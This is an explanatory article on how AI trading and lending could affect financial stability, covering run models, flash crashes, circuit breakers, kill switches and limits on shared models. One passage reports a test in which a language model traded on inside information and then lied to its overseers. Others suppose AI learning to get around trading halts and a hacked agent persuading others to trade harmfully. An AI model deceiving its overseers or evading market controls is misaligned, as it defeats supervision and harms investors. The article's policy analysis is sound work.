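AI may give investors more accurate estimates. This doesn't move the threshold, but it changes how many people run on either side of it. The table compares estimates that can be wrong by up to 0.1 with estimates that can be wrong by up to 0.01, if all errors within those limits are equally likely:

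| Strength of the system (θ) | Investors who run, rough estimates | Investors who run, accurate estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | Survives |
| 0.45 | 15% | 0% | Survives |
| 0.35 | 65% | 100% | Fails |
| 0.30 | 90% | 100% | Fails |

Better information prevents needless selling after a shock the system can withstand, but leads everyone to join the run after a shock it can't. This is the main way AI could calm small shocks and make large ones more severe.

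Speed does move the threshold. Suppose a fraction μ of investors use AI and always get out if they try, while people succeed only with probability p. The threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

If p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with no AI investors, 0.3 when half use AI and 0.4 when all do. A shock that reduces θ to 0.25 is therefore harmless in the all-human market but causes a crisis once half the investors use AI. In the all-human market, half of those who try to leave are too slow, which protects everyone else. The same formula would apply to any technology that helps people leave faster, including the phone banking that probably sped up the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

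AI may also lead investors to rely more on shared information. If public news is accurate enough compared with private estimates, the single threshold can disappear. Everyone staying and everyone running are then both stable outcomes, and a false report could tip investors from one to the other. However, more accurate private estimates have the opposite effect, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't measure which effect is stronger.

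They conclude that AI will probably reduce everyday volatility but increase the risk of extreme events. This goes beyond the model, which covers a single shock and has no prices. It is also in tension with their argument that AI is least reliable in a crisis because each crisis differs from those in its training data. If that argument is right, AI's estimates of θ could be least accurate when the model assumes they are most accurate, and investors who share those estimates might run even though the system is sound.

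In the model, the outcome depends on how severe the shock is, how many investors can leave quickly and how much of their information they share. A run can also become less attractive if investors expect the authorities to provide cash or limit the fall in prices.

### Selling faster than buyers or cash can arrive

Flash crashes are the best-known evidence that fast trading is dangerous, but they are also the best evidence that markets can recover from its effects. Cecchetti and colleagues note that prices have quickly returned to their earlier levels and that few institutions have been affected. Fast programs can buy as quickly as they sell, and they can profit by buying when a price falls far below an asset's value.

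A brief fall can still do lasting damage if lenders act on it. Take the fund from the first section, with £100 million of its own money and £500 million of shares. Suppose the shares fall by 15% and recover ten minutes later. If the lender checks the fund's margin only at the end of the day, the fund loses nothing. If software sells all the shares at the lowest price, the fund receives £425 million, repays its £400 million loan and has £25 million left, while whoever bought the shares gains from the recovery. Crypto exchanges already close positions this quickly, as they did in October 2025.

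Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to differ from high-frequency trading programs, which usually have narrow goals in one asset or a few closely related ones. AI could pursue broader goals across many markets, so its reactions might spread from one market to others, though this is still conjecture. Danielsson and Uthemann also cite the 2017 study by Kirilenko and colleagues as showing that fast traders worsened the 2010 crash by withdrawing together, but that study found that these traders kept trading E-mini futures much as usual.

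The evidence on cash comes from people's decisions, as in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. As Barr warned, agents could make such a run even faster, but they have not yet driven one.

### When losses reach lenders

Most investment losses don't threaten banks. The lender in the example loses money only if the shares fall by more than 20% before it can sell them. After a 25% fall, the shares sell for £375 million, which wipes out the fund's own money and leaves the lender £25 million short, or 6.25% of its loan. For banks to lose £10 billion, £160 billion of such loans would have to lose 6.25% at the same time.

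Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In March 2021 the American investment firm Archegos couldn't meet its margin calls, and its banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. No general crisis followed. In September 2022, losses on British government bonds forced leveraged funds used by pension schemes to sell more of these bonds, and the Bank of England had to buy some. Borrowing, not AI, was the main cause in both cases.

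The usual objection is that banks have much more capital than they did before 2008, so they can absorb such losses. Barr called this capital a "bulwark against spillovers", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. But he also warned that hedge funds' borrowing could turn a sharp reversal in AI investment into fire sales. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also describes euro area banks as strong, but notes that trouble could reach them through funds and other non-banks.

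It can be hard to know in advance which lenders are exposed. Cecchetti and colleagues give the example of AIG, an American insurer whose many links to other firms were largely hidden before 2008. When AIG got into difficulty, its trading partners rushed to close their positions. The researchers fear that AI could make such links easier to hide.

Credit could also become scarce without any sudden selling, if many lenders' models led them to reject the same borrowers, causing some of the defaults the models predicted. This doesn't depend on speed, but there is little evidence that it has ever done damage on the scale of a crisis.

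### Whether authorities can respond in time

Authorities have often acted quickly enough to contain a crisis, though not always to prevent the first losses. In 2022, the Bank of England started buying bonds five days after the budget statement that set off the trouble. The US government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank two days after regulators closed it. In 2010, software automatically paused E-mini trading.

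None of these cases settles the matter, because the pause covered a single market and the other two decisions took days. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that deciding case by case, as central banks prefer to do, may be too slow for a crisis that unfolds in minutes. They also think AI could learn to anticipate trading halts and get around them by using other markets.

If a person at each firm had to approve every action its agents took, the authorities would have more time to respond. But Breeden has said that relying on this for all agents' actions is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). That supports the idea that decisions will get faster, but the authorities may still keep up because they can automate parts of their response too.

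### The European Systemic Risk Board's analysis

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. In December 2025 its scientific committee published a long report by Cecchetti and colleagues that starts from weaknesses the financial system already has. They list five:

- Firms owe money that others can demand at once, but hold assets that are hard to sell quickly.
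- Many firms are exposed to the same risk.
- Firms are tied together by loans and contracts.
- A few suppliers provide a critical service.
- Firms and investors borrow heavily, which magnifies booms and busts.

They then match each of 11 features of today's AI with the weaknesses it could make worse. Difficulty in monitoring AI could worsen all five. The small number of AI suppliers and the use of similar models could each worsen four, while uncertainty about AI's legal status could worsen only one.

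The analysis is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, because these counts don't measure danger. Cecchetti and colleagues say that a feature linked to two weaknesses could be more harmful than one linked to four. Yet their executive summary, which they edited from a draft generated by Google's NotebookLM, lists the features "in order of importance".

The entry on monitoring has some experimental support. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a test in which researchers told a language model to make profits and obey securities law. The model traded on inside information and then lied to its overseers. A supervisor who relied on an agent's own account of its trades could therefore miss such misconduct.

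Dependence on a few suppliers has already caused disruption. In June 2026, an American export-control order covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access. According to The Brussels Times, European users were abruptly cut off and regained access to one of the models only weeks later. The episode shows that many customers can lose the same model at once, but not that this would cause a financial crisis.

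Cecchetti and colleagues also describe a run that could start when people stop trusting an AI model. People tend to lose trust in an algorithm quickly once they see it make a mistake. If many funds had bought the same bonds on one model's advice and someone then found a serious flaw in the model, the funds might all sell those bonds at once, even if prices had not yet fallen.

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude, with qualifications, that existing tools for managing systemic risk are sufficient. In a shorter version of their work, published in January 2026, they say that adjusting these tools is "likely sufficient", but that dependence on a few suppliers, similar models and more cyberattacks may require fundamental changes that go beyond current rules for banks. These include some of the features they link to the most weaknesses.

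### Causing a crisis and making one worse

Danielsson and Uthemann date the first modern financial crisis to 1763 and blame the same three weaknesses for crises ever since: too much borrowing, a rush for cash under stress and a lack of information about who is exposed to whom. A sceptic can fairly say that a crisis doesn't require AI, and that AI isn't the most obvious place to look for the next one.

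But automated decisions could worsen a crisis that they didn't start. Suppose disappointing profits at AI companies cause share prices to fall by 10%, and forced selling adds to the fall. With k at 0.5, the total fall is 20%, which wipes out the fund in the earlier example, but its lender loses nothing. If automated selling raises k to 0.6, the total fall is 25% and the lender loses money too.

More evidence supports the weaker claim that AI could contribute to a crisis by adding to selling already under way. It could do this without controlling most of the market or starting the trouble. Portfolio insurance probably added to the selling in 1987, although economists still disagree about how much.

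### How official assessments have changed

Officials' concern about AI has grown faster than the evidence of harm in markets. In May 2024 the ECB warned of herding and of reliance on a few suppliers, but described adoption by European financial companies as still "in the early stages", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). In October 2025 Hall told the British Parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point.

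By July 2026, the Bank of England thought that rapid advances in AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. In November it added that AI agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, both individually and when they interact. It again presented cyber and operational risks as the main consequence. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also examined what might happen to markets if many agents responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter.

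In its November assessment, the committee was more worried than Hall, but mostly about what agents could do as they spread, since it still found their use in the most important functions limited. The Bank also judged that the UK financial system had been resilient, even though hedge funds' borrowing remained high.

### The Federal Reserve's survey

A much-quoted figure from November 2026 seems to show widespread alarm. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The survey is small, however. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that it had only 23 respondents, and Orrick (2026) puts the number in the spring survey at 20. The result for autumn 2025 comes from PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability*. The percentages correspond to these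 numbers of people:

| Survey | Respondents | Named AI as a risk | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 23 | 30% | 7 |
| Spring 2026 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Autumn 2026 | 23 | 87% | 20 |

The people surveyed are market professionals whom staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York contact for their views. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* says that they work at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms, and that their answers aren't the Fed's own views. An increase from 10 people to 20 is large for such a small group, but it doesn't precisely measure opinion across the industry.

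The figure is also weak evidence about automated decisions. Schroeder (2026) reports in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed survey* that respondents pointed to cyberattacks, complicated ways of financing AI companies, and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings would bring down share prices. Automated selling could make such a fall worse, but respondents were not reported to have raised that concern.

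In a speech three days after the survey came out, Barr warned of further dangers, including herding by AI trading models, manipulation by self-learning programs and faster bank runs, according to CNA. Survey respondents mentioned AI most often as a risk, but they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt could have the most severe consequences, according to Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026).

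## Safeguards that act on the whole market

The dangers Barr listed (herding, manipulation and faster bank runs) have different causes, so no single safeguard would prevent them all. Most current rules on automated trading deal with a simpler danger, one firm's faulty program. They would probably have prevented Knight Capital's accident, but they can't measure how programs from many firms behave together.

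### Testing one firm at a time

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sets out the current European approach in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing explains how national supervisors should apply existing law, but it isn't binding.

A firm must test a trading program before using it and after any material change. It must also show that its systems could handle twice the highest volume of the past six months. "Hard blocks" must stop any order that breaches the firm's limits on price, size or number of messages, and traders may not override them on their own. The firm must watch its trading in real time and be able to shut its programs down. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of an AI system can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

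These rules suit errors like the one that caused the Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022, which prompted ESMA to review firms' controls. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. An execution program received the rest and sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader could dismiss a pop-up of 711 warnings without reading them all. A hard block would have stopped the order.

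Each firm sets limits on its trading programs according to its own strategy and appetite for risk. Suppose 20 firms each cap their programs' sales at £50 million a minute, in a market that can absorb £200 million a minute without a large fall. Together the firms can sell £1 billion a minute, five times what the market can absorb. More thorough testing at any one firm wouldn't reveal this. Sensible safeguards at separate firms can also make a fall worse when they trigger together, as market makers' automatic pauses did in the 2010 flash crash.

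A test of group behaviour has to let firms respond to one another. The Bank of England did this with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms in its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024. The firms described how they would react to a severe shock, learned how the others' reactions had affected the market, and answered again. Some funds were counting on more loans than the banks planned to make, a mismatch that no firm could have found by testing itself. However, the firms had weeks to answer, so the exercise provides little evidence about programs that react in seconds.

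### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

Global guidance on AI also works firm by firm. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial regulators across countries. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from June, offers firms a menu of 12 practices and says they are not an international standard:

- Four cover the whole firm: oversight by the board, a framework for managing AI risks, clear responsibilities and continuous learning.
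- Six cover each use of AI: assessing its risks, choosing a suitable model, managing data, understanding how far people can explain the results, checking performance and keeping human oversight.
- Two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers.

The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the FSB thinks an agent's abilities can change when it is given new tools or prompts.

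Approval triggers should catch many isolated errors. But if a hundred firms all require approval once prices have fallen 5%, their agents will stop at the same moment, including any that were buying. Similarly, firms that follow the practice on choosing a model, by carefully considering their own aims, needs and risks, may all choose the same one. The practice on suppliers covers concentration, but a firm can change only its own suppliers.

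### What each safeguard interrupts

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each firm's orders | One faulty program | Acceptable orders from many firms that add up |
| Circuit breakers and price bands | Fast selling with few buyers | Debts, false beliefs and slow changes |
| Higher margins, set in calm periods | Forced sales | Shared errors and withdrawn quotes |
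| Deposit insurance | Withdrawals out of fear | Moves to better interest rates |
| A kill switch for a faulty model | New orders from that model | Positions it has already built up |
| Limits on dependence on one model | Errors specific to that model | False news and similar risk rules |
| Lending to some randomly chosen applicants whom the model rejects | Slow distortion of lending data | Sudden falls in price |

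None of these does much about tacit collusion, in which every order may be small and orderly.

### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker pauses trading when a price moves too far too fast. The American market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 index with its close on the previous day:

| Fall | Level if the index closed at 6,000 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading pauses for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
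| 13% | 5,220 | The same again |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the day |

On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point. The market-wide circuit breaker then in force required a 10% fall in the Dow, so it never triggered, but today's rule would have paused trading.

Price bands protect individual shares. Shares in most large American companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and most other shares have a 10% band. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Had these bands existed when Accenture was trading at $40, nobody could have sold it for a cent, or for anything less than $38, without a pause first.

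Trading pauses help when buyers are slower than sellers. Suppose funds have to sell £2 billion of shares within five minutes, and potential buyers can raise £100 million a minute. Without a pause, the buyers can raise only £500 million in that time, and the price must fall until it attracts other buyers. If trading pauses for 15 minutes, they have 20 minutes in total and can raise the full £2 billion. A pause also gives people time to check a report like the false Associated Press tweet.

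The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid spread. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the pauses had calmed the market. But its members were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pauses.

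Price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 securities. Most of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. When a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, market makers normally buy the fund and sell the shares short, which closes the gap. But with many shares paused or not yet trading, market makers couldn't value the funds reliably or hedge their purchases. SEC staff found that about a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more during the day, compared with about a twentieth of company shares.

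### China's four-day circuit breaker

On 4 January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies. A 5% move paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and its loss reached 7% within a few minutes of trading restarting. On 7 January the index fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening, and its loss reached 7% a minute or two after the pause. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said it had produced a "magnet effect".

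In the magnet effect, traders rush to sell before a trading halt, which makes the halt more likely. Suppose an investor who needs cash today can sell now at a cost of 0.3% or gradually at a cost of 0.1%. If the market closes before she finishes selling gradually, she is stuck overnight and her cost is 3% instead. If the probability of a closure is p, selling gradually costs 0.1% + 2.9% × p on average, so selling now is cheaper once p is above about 7%. Her sale pushes the index closer to the level that triggers a halt, which raises p for everyone else.

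Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing analysed a similar effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, leveraged investors can't reduce their positions during a halt, so they sell as the threshold approaches. The breaker therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile before it triggers.

China's experience is good evidence that a badly designed breaker can fail, but weaker evidence against breakers in general. After the first pause, the index had to fall only two more percentage points before the market closed, whereas the American thresholds are six or seven points apart. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was due to end on 8 January. The American working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020.

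### Why pauses don't stop slow damage

A trading pause breaks the loop between falling prices and new sales, but it doesn't change what people owe or believe. The leveraged fund that must sell £80 million of shares still has to sell them when trading resumes, unless it finds cash or its lender gives it more time.

Pauses are even less useful when the damage builds up over years. One example is the lender whose surcharge raised its borrowers' default rate from 4% to 8%. If it switched its model off for a day, its records would still contain the defaults the surcharge had caused, and a model retrained on them would predict 8% again. Waiving the surcharge for a random sample of borrowers would help more than a pause, and the model could keep running.

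### A kill switch for faulty AI

Circuit breakers respond to price moves regardless of the cause, but officials at the Bank of England have begun to consider safeguards aimed at AI itself. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, not a plan.

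In September the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). In a less specific passage quoted in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, Bailey wrote that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention" must come before formal regulation.

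Breeden did not say who would use such a switch. There are four obvious candidates:

| Who | What they can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The firm using the model | Its own orders and positions | Has little reason to consider other firms' losses |
| An exchange | All orders on its own market | May not know which AI model is behind an order |
| The model's provider | Requests from all its customers | Can't see their full positions |
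| A central bank or regulator | Reports from many firms and markets | May receive them too late |

The provider could probably act fastest, by suspending access to the model, as one did in June 2026. But that would also stop unrelated work, such as fraud checks, and a provider in another country might not answer to the affected market's regulator.

Whoever holds the switch also needs a reliable signal for when to use it. A sharp fall in prices isn't enough, because bad news causes most sharp falls. Suppose a faulty model causes one in 50 sharp falls, and an alarm detects 90% of those cases but also goes off in 10% of the others. Only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. The rest would stop trading that was reacting to real news. If the alarm went off in only 1% of the other cases, about 65% of its alarms would be correct.

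Direct evidence of a fault would be better. A supervisor could give the suspect model test cases with known answers. Such a test would have exposed the agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment that bought on bad news when the colours were reversed. The supervisor would also need to know which orders came from that model to use the result. A public shutdown might itself start a run, because it would give everyone the same warning at the same moment, unlike the private estimates in the fund game.

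### What stopping hedges and market makers would cost

A kill switch would block some orders that reduce risk. Suppose a pension fund owns £100 million of shares and its program is selling £40 million of futures to hedge them. If the switch stops the program after £10 million and the market falls another 10%, the fund loses £3 million more than it would have with the full hedge. Other funds that expect a shutdown might hedge earlier, adding to the selling.

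The switch would also remove any market makers that used the model. Suppose it stops a fraction s of forced sales and a fraction q of market making. If losing half the market makers doubles how far each sale moves the price, the k in the forced-sales multiplier becomes:

new k = k × (1 − s) / (1 − q)

With k at 0.6 beforehand, the result depends on what the model was mostly doing:

| Forced sales stopped | Market making stopped | New k | Total fall after an initial 1% |
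|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.38 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 0.96 | 25% |

A kill switch steadies the market only if it stops a larger share of the forced selling than of the market making. The authorities would have to know both shares during a crisis, when both can change by the minute.

Many countries banned short selling in 2008 to support share prices, and the results offer some evidence on the effects of stopping one kind of trade across a whole market. In *Short-Selling Bans Around the World* (2013), Alessandro Beber and Marco Pagano studied 30 countries and found that the bans reduced liquidity, slowed the adjustment of prices to news and mostly failed to keep prices up. Stopping a faulty program is better targeted than banning short selling, but a switch that also stopped sound programs could do similar harm.

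### Project Logos

Breeden linked these questions to simulations that the Bank is developing with other central banks. In April the Bank had rejected MPs' complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and told them that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes the main experiment, a joint project of the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language model agents and managers that follow fixed rules run portfolios in a simulated market under the same conditions. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information, divide money between assets and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. BIS's *Project Logos* poster adds the aims of studying whether agents amplify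 stress and testing ways to change their behaviour. The BIS launched the project in June 2026 and had no results to report then.

The comparison with rule-based managers is useful because it could show whether AI is more dangerous than the fixed rules it might replace. Ross and colleagues couldn't test this because they compared their agents with traders who acted at random. But portfolio managers are only one part of a crash, so to test a kill switch, the simulation would also need market makers that can withdraw and lenders that can demand cash. The central banks would have to repeat their tests with many prompts and each new generation of models, because earlier simulations produced very different results even for the same model.

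Breeden suggested that such work could also test whether agents' goals can include the public interest. The market-making program in an earlier example lost £120 on average by quoting in a falling market, but its quotes saved other investors £5,000. If its reward included 3% of that saving, or £150, it would learn to keep quoting. The firm would still lose the £120, so somebody would have to compensate the firm or force it to take part.

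### The argument for limiting dependence in advance

Simulations, monitoring and kill switches all depend on somebody spotting a fault in time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue that this approach can't work for one class of failures. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

They begin with a single agent and borrow a formula that banks use for loan losses:

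expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

Reach is how much an action can affect. If an agent has a 1% chance each year of taking an action that loses 20% of a £5 million account, the expected harm is £10,000 a year.

Next they consider many agents. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance each year of losing £1 million. The average total loss is £1 million a year whether or not the agents share a model, but the bad years are very different. The table gives the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of years:

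| Number of agents | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £44,000 | £1 million |
| 10,000 | £13,000 | £1 million |

As with correlated errors, adding agents doesn't reduce the shared part. Nagaraj and Lee call this a floor that diversification can't lower.

Their claim about monitoring concerns harm that nobody can reverse. Suppose irreversible disasters happen at random at a rate of Λ a year. The chance of at least one in T years is:

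1 − e^(−ΛT)

If Λ is 2% a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is about 18%. A monitor that detects disasters only after they happen leaves Λ unchanged, so the chance remains 18% however good it is. Halving Λ reduces the chance to about 10%. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities must act beforehand, by removing dangerous abilities from agents or by limiting how many agents depend on the same model.

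### The assumptions behind it

This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that review can't intercept an irreversible action before it happens. The second, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, is that the monitoring system can't change how often such actions occur. Together, they almost immediately imply that monitoring is useless against these actions. If monitoring could stop half of them in time, it would lower the ten-year chance from 18% to about 10%, just as halving Λ would.

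Whether the assumptions hold depends on the action. Some actions are at least partly reversible. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the 2010 flash crash, and a bank can hold a suspicious transfer for a day. A forced sale that bankrupts a fund or a run that closes a bank is much harder to undo. The argument is therefore most convincing for failures that spread faster than anyone can check them. It also leaves room for firm-level limits, because a hard block that an agent can't get around removes a dangerous ability in advance.

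Nagaraj and Lee admit that using different models wouldn't be enough either. Agents may copy one another more under stress, which can make them act together even if they share no model. In the usual mathematical model of copying, an initial change grows by a factor of 1/(1 − λ), where λ is how strongly each agent follows the average of the others. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in a crisis, the factor doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. Agents also talk to each other in ordinary language, so a hacked agent might persuade others to make harmful trades even if their computer systems are separate.

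The paper gives a reason to limit dependence on one model, but its numbers are all illustrative, so they can't show whether the limit should be 20% of the market or 60%.

### The price of forgoing the best model

A limit would force some firms to use a model they consider worse. Suppose three models typically misjudge a share's value by £5, £6 and £7, and all agents with the same model make the same error. If everyone uses the best model, the market's average estimate is typically wrong by £5. If a rule divides the agents equally among the three, the result depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated:

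| Correlation between the models' errors | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | £3.50 |
| 0.3 | £4.40 |
| 0.5 | £4.90 |
| 0.7 | £5.40 |

The limit improves the market's estimate if the correlation is below about 0.54. Ross and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.5, so in this example the benefit would be slight. Two thirds of the firms would have to use a less accurate model, which would give them good reason to look for a way around the limit.

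The best model may also be the safest. In Wang and Saxena's tests, for example, Luna held steady after the false White House tweet. A rule limiting Luna to a third of the market would have raised the share of agents that sold from almost none to about two thirds. The limit would have protected investors only against a different report that fooled Luna but not its rivals.

Enforcement would be hard too. A limit on installed models could fail to prevent the concentration that moves prices, because some models trade much more than others, as in Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulations. A limit on orders might take effect during a crisis and stop agents that were buying.

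Regulators could instead require firms to keep a second model tested and ready. This would burden firms less than giving up the best model, and would help if a provider suspended its service or someone discovered a serious flaw. It would not protect against a shared error that nobody had noticed yet.
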